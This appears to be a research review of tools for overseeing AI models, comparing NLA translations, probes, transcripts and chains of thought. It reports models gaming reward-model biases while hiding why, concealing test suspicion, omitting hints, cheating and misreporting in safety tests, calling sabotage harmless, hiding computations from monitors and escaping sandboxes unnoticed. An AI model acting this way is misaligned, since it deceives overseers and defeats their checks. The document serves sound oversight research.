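The test used real conversations with chatbots. For each one, a language model wrote short true accounts, then made false versions by changing one or two claims in each. For example, a "reality-shifting" adventure became a "time-traveling" one. A reconstructor converted the verbaliser's explanation and all the accounts into activations. It succeeded to the extent that the true account's activation was closer to the explanation's than the false ones were. The test compared each reconstructor's outputs only with one another, so the different lengths of the two models' activations didn't matter.

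Some false accounts might be recognisable without any explanation, so Denamganaï repeated the test with the explanation of a different conversation to get a baseline score. The final measure is the percentage of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score that the correct explanation closes. On Qwen's explanations, this was 17.8% with Qwen's own reconstructor and 18.1% with Gemma's. The table shows the own reconstructor's result minus the borrowed one's, in percentage points.

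| Explanations from | True account in its original words | True account paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's verbaliser (96 conversations) | −0.3 | −5.3 |
| Gemma's verbaliser (93 conversations) | +12.2 | −18.0 |

Denamganaï concludes that the Gemma pair shares conventions that an outside reader misses and that the Qwen pair shows no sign of them. Neither difference for Qwen is statistically significant. Gemma's lead is significant, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 19.9 points, but it reversed when another model paraphrased the true account. The reversal is also significant, and Denamganaï hasn't explained it. It is puzzling that a shared convention would help with one wording and hurt with another, and this weakens the evidence that the Gemma pair has one.

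The comparison works like a steganographic gap, with the pair's own reconstructor as the receiver and the borrowed one as the sentinel, so a difference in reading ability can look like a private convention. Gemma's reconstructor may be the better reader, because it was also better than Qwen's at identifying which conversation Qwen's explanations described, although the difference was significant only with paraphrased accounts. Its 12.2-point lead on Gemma's explanations could therefore be partly due to ability. The two reconstructors' tie on Qwen's explanations could also hide a private convention that helped Qwen's match Gemma's.

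If the effects of ability and shared conventions add together, summing the two leads in the first column cancels out the difference in ability. The total, about 12 points, would then be the combined effect of conventions in the two pairs, but it doesn't show how much comes from each pair. The test could also miss a convention that both pairs share. Both were probably first trained on Claude's summaries, so they may have learned some of the same habits.

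Another comparison, by Audrey Anurin, measured reconstruction directly. Denamganaï reports that one model's reconstructor could use explanations written for another model, but doing so lost the equivalent of 20% to 60% of the improvement from reinforcement learning. Some of what joint training adds is therefore specific to the pair trained together. That part could be a private convention or just a better fit to the details of one model's activations.

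### Translating without a partner

Private conventions are less of a concern with methods that don't train a sender and receiver together. An activation oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the target model that receives an activation and a question about it, such as "What language is this text in?", and answers in English. Denamganaï describes its training as supervised, using questions with known answers. Some questions are about a hidden instruction, and others ask for the words just before or after the activation. The correct answers are in ordinary English, so an oracle that used "test" to mean "real" would answer incorrectly.

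The disadvantage of an oracle is that researchers need questions with known answers to train it, and must later think of the right question to ask. An early version of Opus 4.6 replied in Russian to a message in English, and NLA explanations had mentioned Russian well before the reply. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues doubt they would have thought to ask an oracle about Russian. A question can also give the oracle enough of a hint to guess a plausible answer, and the researchers found that rewording a question could change their oracles' scores by up to 10%.

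The logit lens needs no training, so there is no learned translator that could develop a code. It takes an activation from an earlier layer and applies the target model's final step, which converts activations into token probabilities. The result is a list of likely tokens, 30 in Denamganaï's experiments, and the monitor has to work out how they are related. The monitor can't tell from a list containing "user", "Russian" and "English" whether the user is Russian or wants something translated.

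Denamganaï also compared what an activation oracle and an NLA wrote about the same Gemma activations. The NLA's explanations didn't support 71% of the concepts in the oracle's answers, and the oracle's answers didn't support 84% of the concepts in the NLA's explanations. The oracle gave about four concepts per answer, compared with the NLA's twelve, and had received only the general request "Describe this text." In the examples Denamganaï inspected, the oracle described the content of the conversation, while the NLA described the format and plan of the coming reply.

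## What readers learn from transcripts, activations and translations

Even if an NLA uses words in their ordinary senses, a monitor may learn nothing from it that isn't already in the transcript, the text that the model read and wrote. The transcript is also easier to get and contains no translation errors. In several experiments in 2026, readers answered the same questions about the same model using different evidence.

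### One true account and eight false ones

The line-ups that Denamganaï used to look for private conventions also allow a comparison of transcripts, activations and translations. Each line-up contains a true account of a conversation and up to eight altered versions. An altered version is kept only if the words it introduces appear nowhere in the conversation, and if a language model given the conversation picks the true account over it in whichever order the two appear. Some readers get the transcript, some get one activation from near the end of the conversation, and others get the NLA's translation of that activation.

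The score is the share of rivals that a reader ranks below the true account, so guessing gives 0.5. As in the test for private conventions, Denamganaï measures the gain over a floor, which is the same reader's score with evidence from a different conversation:

gain = (score − floor) / (1 − floor)

An AI judge given translations of activations from Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.615, compared with a floor of 0.563. Its gain was 12% of the possible improvement over its floor (0.052/0.437). A reader with a floor of 0.30 would need to score only 0.384 for the same gain. In a full line-up of nine accounts, the judge's scores correspond to naming the true account about 32% of the time with the right translation and 22% with the wrong one.

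The table shows the gains for Qwen, first with the true account in its original words, then with a paraphrase. The entailment model is a small network that estimates whether one text follows from another. The probe uses the activation to predict a numerical summary of the conversation.

| Reader and evidence | Original words | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge, transcript | 99.7% | 91.8% |
| Entailment model, transcript | 62.9% | not tested |
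| AI judge, translation | 12.0% | 12.5% |
| Entailment model, translation | 7.4% | 2.6% |
| Linear probe, activation | 17.3% | 4.9% |

The entailment model's two gains from translations are not statistically significant, and neither is the probe's gain on paraphrases. The judge gained about 25% from translations of Gemma-3-12B's activations, still far less than from the transcript. It gained no more from other ways of turning Gemma's activations into text, with 19% from an activation oracle's answers to a general request and at most 7% from the logit lens.

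The judge did much better with the same translations on an easier task, scoring 0.857 with Qwen's when the alternatives were true accounts of other conversations. It could usually identify which conversation a translation came from, but not whether the user had asked about trademarks or about copyright.

The transcript's advantage comes partly from the test's design, because a judge reading the transcript had already removed the rivals it couldn't reject. The advantage is also expected in theory, since an activation can't contain more about a conversation than the conversation itself does. But an activation can add information about the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), and therefore about what this particular model does with the text.

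### Whether a hint caused an answer

Denamganaï's second experiment addressed a question about Qwen that reading the transcript doesn't settle. Denamganaï gave Qwen each multiple-choice question once without a hint and once with each of four hints, such as a Stanford professor's opinion or code that appeared to reveal the correct answer. Qwen answered with a single letter and no written reasoning.

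In one case the correct answer was A, and Qwen chose B without a hint. When the professor favoured D, Qwen switched to D, so the hint caused the answer. In the matching control, the professor favoured B and Qwen stayed with B. In both transcripts the hint names the letter Qwen chose, and only the run without a hint, which no reader saw, shows which answer the hint caused.

A reader who knows the correct answers can score well without learning anything about Qwen. The hints that changed Qwen's answer always pointed to wrong options, while the control hints pointed to Qwen's own answers, which were usually right. Just assuming that every wrong hint had caused the answer gave a score of 0.82 on one of the two question sets. Denamganaï therefore also scored the readers on subsets where every hint was wrong.

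No reader of the activations or the translations gained more than 8% on any version of the test, and the AI judge gained nothing from the translations on the subsets where every hint was wrong. None of the 465 translations mentioned a hint. They described the question, its topic and the fact that an answer was due. The results for Gemma were similar, and none of its 630 translations mentioned a hint either.

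A linear probe trained to answer this question did find the information. Given one case where the hint had caused the answer and one where it hadn't, the probe ranked them correctly 73% of the time on one set of questions and 72% on the other. Knowing the correct answers could have helped it, but on a subset that ruled this out, it was right 84% of the time. That subset was small, and the 95% interval runs from 67% to 96%. The probe also had the advantage of labelled examples, and Denamganaï chose the position in the text where it worked best. An NLA might mention the hint at another position, but a monitor relying on these translations would have missed information in the activation.

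In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, published in November 2026, Bazzani and Mossing ran a different hint test. They showed Qwen3-8B a series of 30 questions with a black square marking the correct option, then one with the square marking a wrong option. A judge read the translation of the activation at the last square, along with 48 labelled examples, and estimated whether the mark had caused Qwen's wrong answer. The judge's results improved over the first 100 rounds of NLA training but not after that, and changing the NLA's design didn't help. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done otherwise. Denamganaï's probe, which was used on a different model, suggests that they contain at least some.

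### Predicting the effect of an edit

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked similar questions about behaviour that arose in ordinary use. For example, a user gave Gemma-3-27B a program containing a function called randomNum, with parameters named max and min. In 26 of 30 attempts, Gemma said that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, when it returns values from 2 to 11. After the researchers renamed the parameters a and b and changed nothing else, Gemma made the mistake once in 30 attempts, so the original names had evidently misled it.

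An automated investigator ran thousands of experiments like this on real conversations. The researchers turned the results into claims that a particular edit would change how often a particular behaviour occurred. They counted a claim as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and false if it changed the rate by 15 or less. Claude Opus 4.8 then estimated how likely each claim was to be true, using either the transcript alone or the transcript and one tool. The tools were an activation oracle, an NLA and a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation down into features that researchers label afterwards.

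None of the tools improved the predictions. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, Opus's score stayed within about 0.01 of its score with the transcript alone, however many times it could use a tool. The tools didn't help GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro either. For short transcripts, the researchers also gave Opus the NLA's translation of every token, which didn't help.

Opus did use what it read. Sometimes a tool corrected a prediction, for instance by revealing a fact that Gemma had memorised, but about as often it was misleading or left out the relevant information. The translations usually mentioned both the behaviour and the feature of the prompt that the edit would change. But they stated that the feature caused the behaviour for only 0.6% of the claims where the edit had an effect.

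Karvonen and colleagues point out that this kind of prediction isn't useful in itself, since anyone who can run the model can make the edit and see what happens. They also don't know how good a prediction could be, because some effects may be impossible to foresee. The result matters as a warning about questions that no one can answer by making an edit, such as whether an unspoken suspicion affected what a model did.

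In a related experiment, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B were trained to predict their own behaviour and each other's. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, so there was no sign that a model benefits from direct access to its own internal state.

### A small model and a larger one

Translations can still help a reader who can't make full use of the text. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written, and the native language of someone writing in English. They removed texts that gave the answer away. Qwen received either the text or an NLA's translations of several of Qwen's own activations from that text. They worded each question in 32 ways, and Qwen was more accurate with the translations than with the text for almost every wording.

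The translations evidently put information from the text into a form Qwen could use. The researchers chose facts that help a model predict the next word but that a chatbot probably never learns to state. Qwen's activations could therefore reflect a writer's native language even if Qwen couldn't name it when asked.

Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen and needed only the text. A company that checks a small model with a stronger one may therefore learn little about a text's author from translations. A person overseeing a model that notices more than they do could be in Qwen's position, although the experiment included no human readers.

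### A motive planted in training

Translations were more useful when the information was in the model's weights rather than in the conversation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this with an auditing game, in which an AI auditor investigates a model that researchers have trained to misbehave. The model was a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5. Its training data included invented documents about a fictional University of Oxford study of reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. The study listed 52 supposed preferences of reward models, such as chocolate in recipes. Further training taught Haiku to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal why.

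To win, the auditor had to discover that the model knew about these flaws in reward models and was exploiting them; noticing the chocolate wasn't enough. According to Anthropic, auditors with an NLA won 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data. Auditors without one won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

In a typical successful run, the auditor asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate, and read translations of activations from the reply. Some translations described the chocolate as an example of a known bias in reward models. The auditor couldn't have learned this from the transcript, because the model hid its reason. The NLA's training texts didn't include the invented study, but the researchers had built the NLA from copies of the misbehaving model, so its weights contained traces of the study.

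The auditor still failed at least 85% of the time. Translations from an NLA that read a later layer often contained individual preferences but never the idea of exploiting reward models, so the result depended on choosing the right layer. The translations didn't help auditors find significantly more of the odd behaviours. When auditors could search the part of the training data that contained the invented study, they often found the study almost immediately, and the NLA gave them no further advantage.

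Karvonen and colleagues explain why their own result was so different. A planted motive appears in the activations as an idea unrelated to the conversation, such as reward models when the user asks for a recipe, so an auditor can look for whatever seems out of place. In the randomNum example, the cause was the parameter names, which were already in the prompt. A translation that mentions them gives an auditor no more reason to suspect them than anything else in the program.

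Bazzani and Mossing found another case where translations revealed something the model hadn't disclosed. They gave Qwen3-8B impossible clerical tasks, for example ones that relied on a broken lookup tool, and kept the cases where it invented a result without admitting it. Some translations of activations from the invented passage contained phrases such as "mock license records". When Qwen hadn't invented anything, only about 1% of translations suggested that it had. The success rate varied so much between training runs that the researchers didn't use this test to compare NLAs.

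### Unspoken suspicion of a test

Safety tests are less informative if a model behaves well only because it suspects it is being tested. Models sometimes write down this suspicion, but they may also have it without writing it down. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for unwritten suspicions in Claude Opus 4.6. They translated activations from 50 random positions in each of its responses, and another model checked whether any of the translations referred to a test. Two of the researchers graded 186 translations by hand and agreed with the checking model 97% of the time.

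By this measure, Opus showed signs of suspecting a test on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used software-engineering benchmark. The figure was 16% on a test of whether it would take destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files, although Opus never wrote there that it was suspicious. Anthropic reports a rate below 1% for real conversations on claude.ai.

The real conversations are an important control because one false alarm among 50 translations is enough to flag a response. If one translation in 200 mentioned a test by mistake, and the mistakes were independent, 22% of all responses would be flagged. The actual rate was below 1%, which shows that mistakes are much rarer than one in 200 in ordinary use. Coding sessions are more similar to SWE-bench, and the measure flagged 2 of 50, both of them conversations about designing tests.

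The researchers also tried to change the model's suspicion directly. They recorded how its activations differed between a prompt saying it was being tested and a similar prompt that didn't say so. Adding this difference to the activations raised the measured rate on all six sets of tasks they tried, and subtracting it lowered the rate. They also rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to sound more like real requests. For example, an exam question about an unknown compound became a message from someone who had just made it in a lab. The measured rate fell or stayed the same in all eleven, though several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

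In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld accept that, according to these controls, some internal state differs between tests and real use. They object that this state may not be a belief about being tested. It could instead represent how artificial the prompt seems or the typical format of a benchmark, either of which would change the rate in the same way. The experiment with added activations partly answers this objection, because those activations came from a prompt that openly mentioned testing. It shows that the NLA can detect the idea of a test when researchers add it, but not what the NLA detects when they haven't.

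The measure can also miss suspicion. In a scenario where Opus could blackmail an engineer, suspicion of a test appeared more often in what Opus wrote than in the translations of its activations. It was missing even from translations of activations right next to the written suspicion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the rates only to compare one set of tasks with another. The 26% doesn't mean that Opus believed it was in a test on about a quarter of the problems, and a rate of zero wouldn't show that it had no suspicions.

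### False claims in translations

NLA translations often include false details. Claims about what a text says are easy to check, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used them to look for patterns in the errors. The translation for a text about Korean historical records, for example, included the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real set of royal annals that the text didn't mention. Claims about a text's general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and even the false claims were usually somewhat related to the text.

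True claims were also more likely to recur in translations of nearby activations, so the researchers look for repeated themes and give little weight to any single detail. This is sensible for claims about the text, but they didn't test whether it works for claims about the model's reasoning. Errors could also recur at neighbouring positions because the activations there are similar.

The Claude NLAs made false claims at about the same rate throughout training. Denamganaï reports that the share of claims a judge found plausible fell from 21% to 7.6% during joint training of a Qwen2.5-7B pair.

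Bazzani and Mossing made the NLA's translations substantially more accurate by adding 50 rounds of training in which Opus 4.8 rewarded accurate claims about the text and penalised inaccurate ones. Results got clearly worse on only one of their other tests, which measured whether the NLA detected artificially added concepts. When they used the same reward throughout training, the NLA learned to avoid mistakes by being vague. For example, one translation described a notice about Korean classes as an announcement "involving Korean language or cultural participation". In both cases, the reward ignored claims that Opus couldn't check, including claims about the model's internal state, so those may be no more accurate than before.

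### Identifying an activation without explaining it

A translation could be wrong about the model's reasoning even if all its claims about the text were true. Šekrst and Geld give the example of a translation that makes two claims. The first is that an activation responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second is that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the first claim is enough for the reconstructor to rebuild the activation, removing the second doesn't change the score, and neither does replacing it with a false claim that leads to the same reconstruction. A translation can therefore score well by identifying the activation without correctly explaining what the activation does.

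Denamganaï's line-ups fit this argument, since the judge could match translations to conversations but could rarely tell true claims from close rivals. An experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also fits it. When they deleted individual claims from translations, deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction most, but deleting false claims related to the text did more harm than deleting unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld conclude that the reconstructor responds to how close a claim is to the right subject, and only indirectly to whether it is true.

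The strongest evidence on the other side comes from experiments that edited a translation and then changed the model's activation to match. In one, the edited translation said that even numbers were penalised, and Opus then gave more odd ones. Šekrst and Geld agree that this connects the activation to the model's choice. But they say the edit could have had the same effect whether the activation represents a belief about rewards, the wording of the instructions, or a tendency to choose certain numbers.

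Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use translations to suggest explanations, then check them by other means, such as searching the training data. They don't treat a good reconstruction as proof. Karvonen and colleagues question how much these suggestions help. They described the behaviour in four of the NLA paper's case studies, including the replies in Russian, and asked two older Claude models to guess the causes. The NLA's suggested cause was among the first three guesses in 74 of 80 attempts. The researchers already knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier. The models also had to be told which behaviour to explain, whereas an NLA can draw attention to something nobody has asked about.

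Šekrst and Geld propose separating the part of a translation that identifies the activation from the part that explains it, then testing the explanation by editing it. If the edit doesn't change the reconstruction, the reconstruction score doesn't support the explanation, and the monitor should treat the explanation as unverified. If the reconstruction does change, researchers can change the model's activation to match and see whether the model behaves as the edited explanation predicts. This is practical for a rhyme or a choice of number, where the expected change is obvious. It is harder for a hidden motive, because a model might act on it only in situations the researchers haven't thought to create.

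## Is near-English text easier to interpret than the network?

An overseer could rely on the text that networks already write instead of tools for reading activations. Even if training has made that text a little strange, it may still be far easier to understand than billions of weights.

### Four premises

The argument for relying on text has four premises:

1. People can already read English.
2. On hard tasks, a network has to pass its intermediate results through the text it writes.
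3. If training changes how the network uses words, the result will still be mostly English.
4. Working out the changed meanings in a mostly English text is easier than reverse-engineering the network that wrote it.

If all four are true, an hour spent on the messages should teach an overseer more than an hour spent on the network.

Tamera Lanham's 2022 proposal, *Externalized reasoning oversight*, relies mainly on the first two. Lanham suggested making a language model write out its reasoning and overseeing that text, to catch deception while the model is still planning it. This works only if the model's reasoning depends on the text and the wording carries no hidden information.

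The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini made a related case in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023). A language agent is a program that stores its beliefs, goals and plans as English sentences and uses a language model to update them and choose actions. A person can find out what the agent is planning by reading its stored plan. The language model itself is no easier to interpret, so reading the plan helps only if the agent acts on it.

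Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues are more cautious in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025). They recommend reading chains of thought alongside other safety methods and warn that the opportunity to monitor models this way may be fragile. They say a plan might appear in the text because the model can't carry it out without writing, or because the model tends to write things down. Training could remove that tendency without making the model less capable, so the second premise depends on the model needing to write.

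People can read English, which Liu calls the decisive advantage of text over activations. But someone can know every word of a specialised proof and still not follow it. Chains of thought are also often too long for people to read, so another model usually reads them.

### Why long tasks put reasoning into the text

The second premise follows from the design of transformers. An activation at layer 10 depends only on activations from lower layers, at the same position or earlier ones. The KV cache doesn't change this, because layer 10 reads keys and values computed from the output of layer 9. If each layer counts as one step, a model with 60 layers can't perform more than 60 steps that each depend on the result of the one before, however long its prompt is.

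Writing a token removes this limit because the token goes back in at the bottom layer. After 1,000 tokens, the longest possible chain is about 60,000 steps. Every chain that long has to pass through the written tokens, each of which carries at most about 17 bits.

In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons and colleagues distinguish text that a model computes with from text that justifies an answer it already has. Models in earlier studies had used hints without mentioning them, but those hints were simple enough to use without writing anything. When Emmons and colleagues made the hints harder to use, the models wrote out the reasoning they needed. Models could learn to obscure their intentions, but only with a lot of help, such as detailed strategies written by people or repeated optimisation against a monitor that reads the text. The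 researchers expect many kinds of severe harm to require complex planning, which would make the text informative in those cases.

This argument does not cover short computations. A model produces each token in a forward pass, which is one run through its layers, and anything it can finish within that pass never has to appear in the text. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, measures how much a model can work out without writing by giving it maths problems to answer with no written working. According to a Chinese news report on the results, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for models tested earlier.

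*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports a similar result on a broader set of tasks. It estimates that Astra succeeds half the time on tasks that take people between 8 minutes and an hour, probably 15 to 40 minutes. The range is wide because Astra solved nearly every task. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had forecast a time horizon of about 7 minutes by 2028.

These figures measure how long tasks take people, rather than how many steps depend on earlier ones. A network can do in parallel, or recall from training, many things that a person has to work through in order. But Astra also improved greatly on tasks that do require steps in order, such as repeatedly looking up a value and using it to find the next.

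Other developers have seen the same trend. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to lower perplexity in the base model and to some changes in architecture. If so, the second premise weakens as models get better at predicting text, even if no developer wants it to.

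A problem that takes 40 minutes is small compared with a project that takes people days, and a model would probably still have to write out its steps to plan something that large. But it might decide to leave one bug in a program or do badly on a test without writing any steps.

Even when a result has to pass through the text, it may not be readable there. GPT-5.5 hid 24 intermediate values from a knapsack problem in its text, which shows that a model can write down a long calculation without revealing it. Most attempts at this have failed, though, so for now a model that needs to write one down will usually have to do it openly.

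A model that fed its activations back to itself instead of tokens could reason at length without producing any text to interpret. The experts interviewed for UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* disagreed about the future of such designs.

### Reasoning that is readable but misleading

An overseer can understand a sentence without knowing whether it is true or gives the model's real reason for acting. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave models hints and looked at cases where the hint had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The other chains of thought were in ordinary English but left out the hint's effect on the answer.

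More recent models have left out admissions of cheating. *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, from The Decoder, reports that models in UK AISI's cybersecurity tests described their cheating as wrong in fewer than half of cases when asked about it. They often presented forbidden actions as permitted, and they didn't flag them in their reasoning either. In one misconfigured, unsolvable test, UK AISI found that a model had run code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own systems, which set off a security alert. A monitor has a better chance of catching cheating by checking the steps described in a chain of thought against the rules than by searching for a confession.

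Reading the chain of thought can also expose a false final answer. UK AISI studied cases where a model's earlier reasoning included sabotage and the model then continued it. Claude Mythos Preview reasoned about the sabotage in its chain of thought but told the user its work was harmless in 65% of these cases, compared with 5% to 8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. UK AISI doesn't know why Mythos Preview did this more often.

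Evaluators with access to a model's chain of thought also use it as a primary way to tell whether the model suspects it is being tested, according to Apollo Research (2026). Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark have all written that they might be in a test. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in a UK AISI test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

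Models don't always write down their suspicion that they are being tested. In *Claude Mythos Preview hides its reasoning*, akulakov summarises an Anthropic analysis in which about 29% of test sessions showed signs of this suspicion in the activations but not in the text. When Anthropic suppressed those signs, the model became somewhat more willing to cooperate with misuse and somewhat more deceptive. A similar intervention on Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised its misalignment score from 0% to 8%, according to *Balancing Rigor and Utility*. Changing activations can have other side effects, so the 8% score may not reflect how the model would behave in real use. But someone reading only the transcripts would have had no reason to doubt the original score of 0%.

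### Altered language and misleading language

The last two premises are more plausible for a language that has drifted than for one a sender uses to mislead. Suppose training has changed the meanings of a random 1% of words, and five words in a message matter to the monitor. The monitor then has about a 5% chance of misreading at least one of the five. A sender that can choose which words to use in a private sense can include all five.

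Consistent changes also leave evidence. Anyone who compared the French-to-English network's sentences with the pictures would soon have worked out that "punk" meant "child". But a deceptive sender could use a word in its private sense once, when it mattered, and normally everywhere else. The monitor would have no other examples of the private sense to compare it with and might not realise there was anything to decode.

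How close the text stays to English depends on the training. The translation network's English stayed much closer to normal when the researchers rewarded other things besides the quality of the German. We can therefore reasonably expect the third premise to hold only if developers take steps to keep the text close to English.

A model needs control over its written reasoning to mislead a monitor deliberately. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that leading reasoning models had little such control. By November, OpenAI had found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase it, and expected monitoring to get harder as models improve. According to 凤凰网, UK AISI found that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving out content when told to, but still struggle to keep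 this up over tens of thousands of words. Because those models were following explicit instructions, the result doesn't show how often a model would leave out content unprompted.

Developers can make models evade monitors more without penalising anything in the chain of thought. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, models trained on documents that describe monitors or the design of safety tests learned to evade monitors and looked safer on benchmarks. A model could learn from such documents what a monitor searches for and avoid writing it.

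### Reading the network one neuron at a time

The fourth premise also depends on how hard the network is to understand, and some researchers now think understanding it is much easier than they used to believe.

A neuron is a unit inside a network's layers. It calculates one number, and the network multiplies a fixed list of numbers by it and adds the result to the activation. Anthropic (2023) described neurons as a poor unit for human understanding because many respond to things that seem unrelated. The best-known example, in the image model InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

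Researchers therefore studied the features that sparse autoencoders find, and used attribution graphs to map which features influenced one another as the model produced an answer. In the Dallas experiment, they swapped the Texas features for California ones and so learned that Claude had used an intermediate step it never wrote down.

They could not conclude that the model was doing only this. Anthropic acknowledged in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* that the method captured only a fraction of the computation, and that analyzing a prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours of human work. Features from sparse autoencoders also need checking, because common quality measures often can't show whether a feature reflects something the network learned.

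In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that researchers had misread the neurons. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata now thinks the neuron for cats and cars detected a V shape they share. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative outputs separately. About 7% more have two related jobs, and Cammarata doesn't yet understand 2% to 4%. A 2023 OpenAI project that Cammarata started had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

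The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and whether weak responses are included. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata regards the figure as a rough guide and thinks it matters more why one neuron responds to all of these things.

Two papers from November 2026 support parts of this view. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic, examines what a neuron adds to the model's output, regardless of what makes it respond. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Making a model misstate a fact usually required changing many neurons, but most of them represented something related to the fact.

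Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, used AI agents to write descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Given a description, a judge could tell passages that strongly activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is an easy test, like matching a translation to the right conversation, and telling apart two closely related passages would be harder. When the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron responses in the parts of the model they studied, the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%.

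inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% between the smallest model and the largest, while the number of neurons needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. At that rate, a passage of 100 tokens involves nearly 29 million neuron responses. Accurate descriptions of all of them would still leave an overseer to work out how they combine.

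Most questions about a network don't require examining every neuron. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders do, and they traced the neurons that mattered for particular outputs. Researchers can therefore trace a computation without first training a separate model.

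Some experts think Cammarata promises too much in his essay. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand under 0.01% of the workings of leading models. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, since a person can know what nearly every part of a machine responds to without knowing how the parts produce its behaviour.

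The fourth premise therefore still holds if the alternative is reverse-engineering the whole network. But an overseer rarely needs to do that, just as a monitor rarely needs to decode every word of a message. The overseer can use a probe to check one thing, such as whether a model suspects it is being tested, without understanding the rest of the network.

### Cost, coverage, errors and training pressure

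If an attribution graph for a 50-word prompt takes three hours to interpret, the overseer covers about 0.3 words a minute, nearly 900 times slower than reading. But the graph gives the overseer more information about each word, and AI agents now do some of the work that took people hours in 2025. Probes take little compute to run once trained, and *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a UK AISI report from May, notes that developers have begun to use simple ones in production. However, each probe needs its own labelled examples.

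Text is better than activations for finding problems that nobody thought to look for. Someone reading a chain of thought about a spreadsheet will notice a plan to delete the backups, whereas a probe for deception about the spreadsheet may miss it. However, *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong. If that reasoning looks innocent, the monitor has little other evidence of the problem. Activations can fill some of these gaps because they include steps and suspicions that the model never writes down.

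If a model writes that a file contains 40 rows, a monitor can count them, but if it writes that it chose a method because the method was simpler, the monitor may have nothing to check that against. With activations, researchers can test a cause directly by changing a feature and seeing whether the behaviour changes. But descriptions of neurons can be wrong too. If an explanation relies on 20 neurons and each description has an independent 90% chance of being right, the chance that all 20 are right is only about 12%.

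Training puts more pressure on text than on activations, because developers often reward or penalise what models write. A model trained against a probe could also learn to represent the same thing in a way the probe misses. But ordinary training doesn't score a model on what a probe finds, so probes have some protection as long as developers keep them out of the reward.

Experiments on unlearning, which aims to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, show that training can change a model's output without changing its knowledge. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that most of the unlearning methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and examining neurons helped to show how. Examining neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviour in fine-tuned models. As detectors of harmful text, neurons generally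 did better than keyword searches but worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

An overseer who uses neither text nor activations can monitor only the model's actions. UK AISI tested this by asking models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what they can do, while a monitor checked only their actions. 凤凰网 reports that in the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 without its safeguards escaped unnoticed in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught almost every escape that needed the most complicated actions.

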